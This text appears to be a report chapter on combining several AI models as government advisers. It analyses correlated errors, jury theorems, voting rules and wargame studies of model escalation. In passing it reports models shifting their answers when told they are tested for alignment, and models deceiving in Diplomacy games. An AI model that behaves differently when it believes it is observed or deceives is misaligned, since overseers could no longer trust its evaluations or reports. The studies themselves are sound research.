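Most of the studies so far used exam questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used forecasts, which are closer to strategic advice. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, an average of 0.77. The models may have known some outcomes from their training data, but leaving out the 154 most suspicious questions made no real difference. Spiro concludes that the three models act as one "oracle with noise".

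The number alone does not show that, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two advisers ignore the question and each toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 30% and 70%. Each adviser's error is −0.7 or −0.3 when the event happens and +0.3 or +0.7 when it doesn't, so their two errors always have the same sign. If half of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each adviser's coin adds 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. That is higher than Spiro's figure, even though the advisers have only the events in common.

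Advisers with some skill can produce nearly the same result. Suppose each says 85% or 45% with equal chance when an event is going to happen, and 15% or 55% when it isn't, and that their choices are otherwise independent. Their errors correlate at 0.75, and their average squared error (the Brier score) is 0.163, close to the 0.161 of the best model in Spiro's study. If two advisers instead always said 0% or 100% and were independently wrong 17% of the time, their Brier score and error correlation would both be 0.17. Because the baseline correlation depends heavily on how cautious the forecasts are, nobody can work out the excess over it from 0.77 alone.

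A better test is to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. The outcome is the same within each group, so it cannot produce any correlation there. In both invented examples with skilled advisers, the result would be zero. A positive correlation in the real data would mean that something else makes the models' forecasts rise and fall together. That could be a shared misconception, but it could also be sound evidence available to all of them.

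Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier work. Correlations among humans answering the same 568 questions would have been a fairer comparison, because their errors would have been measured against the same outcomes.

Two of his findings still hold. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove an error they all make in the same direction. The correlation of 0.77 also shows that averaging these three models removes little of their total error, whatever the cause. But the leader can't tell from the correlation whether the models share a flaw that another adviser would avoid. The Metaculus community did much better, with a Brier score of 0.084, but its members could update their forecasts as news came in.

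Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had begun to copy the models. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT, he found no significant movement towards the models' answers beyond what the events explained. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured, so it is weak evidence that human analysts have stayed independent.

### A weaker model can be the harder one to replace

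In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic provide evidence against treating all leading models as one adviser. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model with extra training in forecasting on 113 yes-or-no questions that resolved between May and July 2025. They then scored all 101 ways of combining five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

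Grok ranked only third when the models worked alone, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the best team's score by about 0.6 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two made similar forecasts and either could replace the other.

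An identity called the ambiguity decomposition explains how this can happen. Let *p* be one adviser's forecast, *m* the average forecast of the panel and *y* the outcome. Each adviser's squared error can be split up:

(*p* − *y*)² = (*p* − *m*)² + 2(*p* − *m*)(*m* − *y*) + (*m* − *y*)²

Now average this over all advisers. The forecasts' deviations from their own average add up to zero, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging what is left gives:

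(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*p* − *y*)² − average of (*p* − *m*)²

The squared error of a panel's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three advisers in the border case put the chance of attack at 15%, 25% and 50%, and the attack comes. Their squared errors average about 0.512 and the variance is about 0.022, so the average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49. A member whose forecasts differ from the others' increases the variance, which can make up for that member being somewhat less accurate.

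By the identity, disagreement helps a panel only when it adds more to the spread than to the average error. If no attack comes, the 50% forecast adds more to the average error than to the spread, and the panel would have done better with another forecast of 20% in its place. The panel always does at least as well as its average member, but it can do worse than its best one. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

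Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions, so Grok's advantage could well be smaller on new ones. They calculated no confidence intervals, and they regard the ranking of the models' contributions as more reliable than the size of each contribution. Including Grok may also have a drawback, since it has sometimes answered political questions by looking up its owner's views.

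### Testing candidates on one's own questions

None of these studies tested models on troop build-ups or treaty negotiations. A government with a record of its own past forecasting questions can use them to test models on these subjects directly.

1. Collect questions that resemble the decisions ahead and whose answers became known after every candidate's training data ends. Otherwise a model may remember the outcome. Aim for a few hundred. If two models are each wrong on 20% of 200 questions, independence predicts eight joint errors, and a model that errs on half of the other's errors produces about 20. With 40 questions, the figures are 1.6 and four, too close to tell apart.

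2. Give every model the same evidence, dated before the outcome, in a separate session. Shuffle the order of any answer options. Ask each question several times to find random slips, but don't treat a steady answer as a correct one. When Ding's runs of GPT-4.1 on difficult science questions gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

3. Score each model alone and drop any that is much worse than the rest. A poor model can look independent merely because its mistakes are random.

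4. Count joint errors and compare them with the number that independence predicts. For probabilities, correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. Report missed attacks apart from false alarms. If only five of 100 build-ups ended in an attack, models that always predict an exercise will look 95% accurate and share all five misses.

5. Read the joint errors one by one. Some will turn out to be mistakes in the government's own record of what happened. Others will trace back to a misleading briefing, which a different model would not have corrected.

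6. Choose the panel on half of the questions and test it on the other half. Remove each model in turn and see how much the score falls, as Aitchison and colleagues did. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a statistical way of including the correlations in the choice, but with three or four candidates, trying every combination is simpler.

7. Repeat the test when a developer replaces or retrains a model. The old error record belongs to the old version, even if the product keeps its name.

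## Calculating how much each added model helps

A government that has recorded how often its candidate models are wrong together can estimate how much a third, fifth or ninth model would help. The calculation starts from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which describes the best case, a panel whose members' errors are unrelated. Correlated errors reduce the gain from each added model, and some kinds of correlation limit the panel's accuracy no matter how many models are added.

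### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: every member votes for exactly one option, all members are equally likely to be right, that probability is above one half, and nobody's vote depends on anyone else's or on an outside influence. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%.

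Suppose five independent AI advisers say whether the neighbour in the border case will attack within thirty days, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

- All five are right in 0.8⁵ = 32.77% of cases.
- Exactly four are right in 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 40.96% of cases.
- Exactly three are right in 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.48% of cases.

A majority vote of five advisers would be right 94.2% of the time. Three advisers would reach 89.6% and nine would reach 98.0%, so each extra pair adds less than the one before. Voting lowers accuracy when advisers are wrong more often than right. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority of five would be right 31.7% of the time.

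Keeping the advisers apart does not make them independent in the sense the theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, 2021) points out that people who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading evidence. The same is true of models given the same briefing in separate sessions.

### The effective number of votes

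To measure the loss, score each adviser 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let *k* be the number of advisers, *s*² the variance of each one's score and *r* the correlation between any two. The variance of the total score is the sum of *k* variances of *s*² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

*s*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With *n* independent advisers, the variance of the average would be *s*²/*n*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

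*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0, this is simply *k*. With any positive correlation, it can never exceed 1/*r*, however many advisers join the panel.

| Advisers | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.39 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

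Correlations differ between pairs of models. If the scores have similar variances, the average correlation across all pairs can replace *r*, which lets us compare candidate models. Suppose a government already uses two models with a correlation of 0.6, which together count as 1.25 votes. Adding a third model that correlates at 0.6 with both raises the total to 1.36, while adding one that correlates at 0.2 with both raises it to 1.8, about five times the gain.

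Asking the same model again is usually the worst way to enlarge a panel. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 fairly small open models in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. When the models made rough numerical estimates, about 87% of the squared error came from biases shared by a model's answers to the same question, and averaging the copies reduced the error by only about 6%. The effective number of votes does not reflect a bias that is the same on every question, because a constant error adds nothing to the variance.

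### Nine models worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. The first five models supplied nearly two of those votes.

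The nine-model panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A majority vote of three independent advisers with the panel's average accuracy of 67.5% would have been right on about 75%.

All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on fewer than one. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

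Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Having the models reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94, and keeping only the best model from each company lowered it to 1.93. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies.

The test items were language-inference questions labelled by people, not strategic questions. Some sentence pairs were ambiguous, so several models may have shared a defensible reading that most of the labellers rejected. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the labellers agreed. Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six votes, but this comparison is too favourable to people because he drew each label separately from the mix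 of human answers to an item, and those same answers had determined which label was correct. A government should use his method to test its own panel rather than assume that the panel will also be worth 2.18 votes.

### A cause that misleads every adviser

Now suppose that in 10% of cases, a common cause such as a false briefing leads all five advisers to the wrong answer. In the other 90%, their errors are independent. Each adviser is still right 80% of the time overall, so each must be right 0.8 / 0.9 = 88.9% of the time when the errors are independent.

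The majority of the five advisers is then right in 98.8% of the sound cases and in none of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.988, or about 89%, compared with 94.2% for independent advisers. As in the earlier example of the false briefing, adding advisers cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the jury theorem assumes that votes are independent once everything that influences several voters is held fixed. Under this assumption, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share of cases in which they favour neither answer.

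### Why the average correlation does not settle the majority's accuracy

In the common-cause example, two given advisers are both wrong in 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11.1% of cases. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 4%. Dividing the difference by the variance of each adviser's errors, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, gives a correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, five advisers provide 1.8 effective votes.

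In 1989, the statisticians Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong described another way that votes can become correlated. In their model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides independently. The leader has no vote but is as accurate as the voters. For AI advisers, the leader could be one influential text that all the developers used in training. Karge shows that the correlation between two voters equals the square of the probability of copying. If each adviser copies two-thirds of the time, the correlation is 4/9, or about 0.44, the same as in the common-cause example.

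The two panels nevertheless perform quite differently:

| Advisers, each right 80% of the time | Independent errors | Common cause, *r* = 0.44 | Opinion leader, *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 82.2% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 81.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 80% |

With an opinion leader, accuracy peaks at three advisers and then declines. When the leader is wrong, each adviser is right only 27% of the time (0.8 × 1/3), so the panel can outvote the leader only by luck, which becomes very unlikely as the panel grows. If the advisers copied the leader less than 37.5% of the time, each would still be right more often than not when the leader was wrong, and a large enough panel would nearly always be right. This would require a correlation below about 0.14, far lower than the correlation among Kohli's models.

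In a 1992 theorem, as summarized by Lundberg (2017), the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that Condorcet's result still holds if the average correlation goes to zero as the group grows. That could happen in a large electorate whose members mostly have separate sources of information. There is little reason to expect it of AI advisers, since the tenth model may well resemble the first nine about as much as they resemble each other.

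Even for three advisers, accuracy and correlation leave the result wide open. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated the best and worst outcomes for three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. In 100 cases, the jurors could divide in either of these ways:

| Number of jurors who are right | Worst division | Best division |
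|---|---|---|
| Three | 55 cases | 45 cases |
| Two | 15 cases | 45 cases |
| One | 30 cases | 0 cases |
| None | 0 cases | 10 cases |
| Majority right | 70 cases | 90 cases |

The jurors make 75 individual errors in both columns. In the worst division, 60 of them come in pairs, and two errors are just enough to defeat a majority of three. In the best division, 30 come in threes, so the third error in each of those cases does no further harm. The worst panel is right less often than a single juror, while the best is right more often than independent jurors, who would reach 84.4%. Kaniovski's figures are limits, and a real panel will probably fall between them. To find out where, one has to count how often the majority was right on past questions, because the pairwise correlations alone are not enough to calculate it.

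### When the best member beats the panel

A panel can do worse than its best member even when its members' errors are independent. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker advisers often outvote the stronger one when it is right. Each of the two would have to be right more than 75% of the time for adding them to improve accuracy.

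Correlation makes this more likely, because the weaker advisers then tend to be wrong together. Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of language items. On one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. On the other, the best model scored 91.2% and the panel 88.7%. On the original set, six of the panel's nine members were ones whose individual removal made it more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the average member, but its errors were closely correlated with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

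Giving better models more weight did not help much. The errors put the panel 22 points below what Kohli's simulation predicted for independent models of the same quality. Weighting the votes by accuracy recovered 0.2 of these points, and the best of the stable methods recovered about a tenth of the corresponding loss on any set of items. Using only the best model isn't a complete answer either, because the user has to know which one it is. Kohli identified it from the answer key, but a government would have to choose based on past questions and hope that the ranking holds in the next crisis.

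In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, panels were more useful for numerical estimates than for votes. Mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on mathematics and knowledge questions, but a team of five small models beat its members on rough estimates. An estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low, while a wrong vote counts against the right answer. This is another reason to ask advisers for the probability of an attack rather than just a yes or no.

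Counting votes also ignores the arguments behind them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a model finds the step where several lines of reasoning diverge and compares the evidence for each branch. On average, this was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the correct answer 65% of the time. The models were small and the problems had clear solutions. The method also needs disagreement, so it cannot help when every adviser makes the same mistake.

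### What a unanimous answer is worth

A leader will probably feel safest when all five advisers agree, but whether that is justified depends on why the advisers might be wrong. The next table shows how often the majority is right after each kind of vote for the independent and common-cause panels above.

| Vote | Independent errors | Common cause in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.9% | 83.3% |
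| 4–1 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 3–2 | 80.0% | 88.9% |

In the common-cause example, all five advisers are right in 0.9 × 0.889⁵ = 49.9% of cases and all wrong in just over 10%. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 83% of the time, hardly better than a single adviser's. A lone dissenter makes the majority more credible, because the dissent shows that the common cause is absent.

That last result depends on a common cause always misleading every adviser. If it instead gives each adviser a 90% chance of being wrong, and overall accuracy stays at 80%, unanimous answers are right 89% of the time and 4–1 majorities 91%. A leader shouldn't treat one dissent as a sign that the majority is right. But in both versions, unanimity is much weaker evidence than it would be from independent advisers.

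A unanimous answer can be less convincing when it comes from more advisers. If a common cause sometimes misleads all of them, a unanimous answer is right 86% of the time with three advisers, 83% with five and 76% with nine. The common cause makes all nine give the same wrong answer whenever it occurs, while their occasional independent mistakes mean they rarely all give the right one.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They took error rates from earlier experiments, in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time and an innocent suspect an estimated 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups were so biased that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect was initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses could then make guilt 95%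 certain. With such a bias in only one line-up in 10,000, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaked at five unanimous witnesses and was lower with ten than with three.

They connect this with a rule in the Talmud that the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that a sentence had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Still, an ordinary capital case had 23 judges, and under the assumptions of the line-up example with a 1% bias, agreement among 23 witnesses would leave the chance of guilt barely above one half.

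In the border case, the important figure is the chance of an attack when all five advisers say none is coming. Suppose the chance was 15% before they answered, and each adviser is equally accurate whether or not an attack is coming. If the advisers were independent, their unanimous reassurance would reduce it to about 0.02%. If a common cause were at work in 10% of cases, it would fall only to 3.4%, around 200 times as high.

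The neighbour's behaviour could weaken the reassurance further. A government that is planning an attack has more reason to plant a comforting message than one that is holding an exercise. In a variation on their Roman pot example, Gunn and colleagues note that if the hidden failure is more likely when one answer is true, signs of the failure are evidence for that answer. Suppose a neighbour planning an attack deceives all five advisers 30% of the time, a neighbour holding an exercise doesn't try to, and the advisers are otherwise right 88.9% of the time. A unanimous "no attack" then leaves an 8.7% chance of attack. That is above the 5% threshold of the leader who puts the harm avoided at twenty times the cost, so this leader should mobilise despite the panel's unanimous answer.

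### How many votes to require

A leader does not have to follow the majority. One option is to stand down only if all five advisers say that no attack is coming. The stricter rule should miss fewer attacks at the price of more needless mobilisations, but how many attacks it saves depends on the correlation:

| Rule for standing down | Attacks missed | Needless mobilisations during exercises |
|---|---|---|
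| Three of five say "no attack", independent errors | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five say it, independent errors | 0.03% | 67% |
| Three of five say it, common cause | 11% | 11% |
| All five say it, common cause | 10% | 50% |

If the advisers were independent, the stricter rule would prevent almost every missed attack. With the common cause, it reduces missed attacks by only one percentage point, because no voting rule can catch an attack that every adviser has missed. It also still causes mobilisation in half of all exercises.

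Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied voting rules using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Li and Hai used half of the items to estimate error rates and correlations and choose voting rules, and the other half to test those rules. Accounting for the correlations and for the relative severity of wrong approvals and wrong rejections reduced the average loss by about 16% compared with majority voting. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for severity and one-fifth from accounting for the correlations.

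A leader should therefore decide how much worse a missed attack is than a needless mobilisation before anyone refines the correlation estimates. Including the correlations still changed the best rule in 41% of the weighted cases. Li and Hai also show that when errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a weaker sign of quality. In the border case, the bad proposal would be to stand down when an attack is coming, and an adversary's deception would produce this pattern of errors.

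Open models from different families had an estimated correlation of about 0.6. This is the correlation between hidden scores that the researchers assume lie behind each yes-or-no answer. Such correlations are usually higher than those between the answers themselves, so the figure is not comparable with Kohli's 0.391. In a simplified version of the researchers' statistical model, a majority vote among an unlimited number of advisers, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong in about 14% of cases at that correlation. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them was barely better than a single answer.

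A government can use its own past questions to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong, without any of these models. If its panel gave a unanimous answer to 120 of them and was wrong on ten, the observed error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%. The interval for missed attacks will be much wider, because past attacks are rare.

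## Testing the models for a shared tendency to escalate

A government can check its panel's past forecasts against events, but it cannot check recommendations this way, so a bias shared by all the models could go unnoticed. The models might all be too ready to escalate a dispute by taking more forceful steps, or they might all be too reluctant to use force.

### Why comparing the models cannot reveal it

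Suppose several advisers rate how forcefully a country should respond to a threat, from 0 for doing nothing to 10 for attacking first. Each rating is the sum *a* + *b* + *e*, where *a* is the sound answer, *b* is the bias they all share and *e* is the adviser's own deviation. Subtracting one rating from another removes both *a* and *b*, so the differences between ratings can't reveal the shared bias. Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 are equally far apart whether the sound answer is 6 or 3. Adding more advisers does not help, because their individual deviations cancel out and the average approaches *a* + *b* rather than *a*.

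In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war as a country's leader. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average answer was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Comparing the models using only the second set of answers would not reveal the drop. The experiment also doesn't show which average is closer to good judgement.

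Detecting a tendency that the models share requires comparing them with a standard from outside the panel. Human experts can respond to the same scenarios, although they disagree with each other and may share a tendency of their own.

Historical cases are another possible standard. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel after a build-up that Israeli military intelligence had largely explained away, partly as an Egyptian exercise. An official could turn this into a version of the border case and see what the advisers recommend. But the models' training data covers the war, so they may recognize it even under invented names. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the build-ups that ended in an attack better than the ones that came to nothing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project that used language models to replay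 the two World Wars and has the same problem that the models may remember the events.

The remaining standard is consistency. Some changes, such as listing the options in a different order, should not alter the advice. If they do, at least one answer is wrong, even if the evaluator cannot tell which. Consistency is not enough, however, because an adviser that always recommends force would pass every such test.

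### The first wargame studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play wargames in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The nations they played tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most.

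Their scoring system weights rare events heavily. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that a peaceful action scored as low as −2 and a nuclear one as high as 60, so it takes 30 peaceful actions to offset one nuclear strike. A model that is peaceful most of the time can therefore have a high average score. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that escalatory actions were less common than peaceful ones. It also cites a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1, which found similar risks that better reasoning did not remove.

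Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare the models with. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a game about a crisis between the United States and China played by both models and national security experts. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive. The game had no nuclear options and the models are now old, but governments need this kind of comparison with experts.

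Elbaum and Panter then showed that the score depends on the user's prompt and settings as well as on the model. They reran a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. Reducing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Prompting the model to reason privately about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76. They conclude that alarm about escalation is premature. They scored only how much the nations escalated, not whether the nations achieved their aims, so the lowest score need not reflect the best judgement.

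### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate game in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options, which the models saw only as verbal descriptions, ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

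At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence.

All three models seem to share this tendency. But they differed greatly in other ways, especially how they responded to deadlines. The table counts only games between different models.

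| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear threats and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Its median peak on Payne's scale rose from 175, the step he calls nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower step and the game's random accidents pushed it higher.

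GPT-5.2 played only 12 games. If its six wins had fallen at random among them, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. Payne also notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios and did not vary them separately, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The pattern is still worth testing for, because leaders who must decide within days also face a deadline, and an evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have called it passive.

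### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI published a much larger test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, which the team turned into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and extra sentences. They put each prompt to each of eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. The models recommended a course of action for a country such as India or France, choosing from a fixed list of options shown in random order.

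In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its responses. The other scenarios covered arms control agreements, action against another state's nuclear programme (non-proliferation) and whether a state should build its own nuclear weapons (proliferation). Jensen and colleagues also tested whether the answers within each of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance.

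| Subject | Scenarios | Pairs of models that differed, of 28 | Prompts where all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | 27 | 43% |
| Arms control | 25 | 10 | 65% |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | 5 | 63% |
| Proliferation | 25 | 0 | 99% |

The 27 differing pairs show that the models do not escalate equally, but all eight could still be too forceful by different amounts. A shared tendency would be hardest to detect in the proliferation result. Almost every response from every model advised against building nuclear weapons, whichever country was asking, although several real governments with strong reasons to fear their neighbours have decided to build them. The models' advice may be excellent, or every developer may have trained its model to give it, and we cannot tell which from the agreement of eight models from eight companies.

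Restraint on one subject did not carry over to another. Claude never recommended nuclear use and was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Some of these refusals came from the test's format, which offered only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

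Because agreement between runs was low, someone who asks a model only once may get a recommendation it would not repeat. On 24% of escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so on 42% of them. Gemini was the most consistent model, giving the same answer five times on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

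### Signs of excessive caution

The border case raises the opposite worry, that every adviser is too slow to recommend force. GPT-5.2's games without a deadline are the clearest example. When it played itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, a step below posturing, although one side slowly lost territory throughout. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught the model to avoid escalation even when this meant losing, but he can't verify this from outside OpenAI.

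GPT-5.2 also underestimated how far its opponents would escalate, forecasting their moves about 43 points too low on average on a scale that runs up to 1,000. Gemini's forecasts were about 55 points too high, and Claude's were nearly right. Biased forecasts are more dangerous in the border case than biased recommendations, because the leader can overrule a recommendation but has little other evidence about the chance of an attack. Since the three models' errors differed, comparing their forecasts would at least have exposed a disagreement.

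An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had a similar result. They had models play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did badly against hostile opponents as a result, while Google's Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated. Studies of the board game *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate alliances and can break them, found that models negotiated well but were prone to deceive.

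Results from diplomatic simulations are mixed. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of MBA students had received in four simulations, which covered the Arctic, the Middle East, a crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan, and an American wildfire. In each round, players chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Picking at random would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the students' decisions were hardly predictable from the models'.

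Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but so did the students. Some of the increase therefore probably came from the scenario, though without the students for comparison the increase would have looked like another tendency of the models to escalate. The models' written explanations were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little reasoning about how an adversary might exploit the situation, so they gave a milder impression than the actions did. The students were not experts, so a model that differed from them was not necessarily wrong.

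### Do the results apply to an adviser?

In the games of Payne and of Rivera and colleagues, models played leaders and carried out their own decisions, whereas an adviser makes recommendations that a person can reject. The benchmark is closer to the border case because its models give recommendations, and it showed far less nuclear use than Payne's games did. But Payne's crises lasted many turns against an opponent who was also escalating, while the benchmark used single questions. Neither study tested a model in both roles on the same scenario, so the effect of the role remains unclear.

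The rules of a game can also reward force. On each turn of Payne's game, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful its action was, and a large enough lead ended the game. Conceding brought no lasting peace or other benefit that counted as success, so refusing to concede was partly sensible play. Payne also assigned one side the role of aggressor and told some players that their opportunity might not come again.

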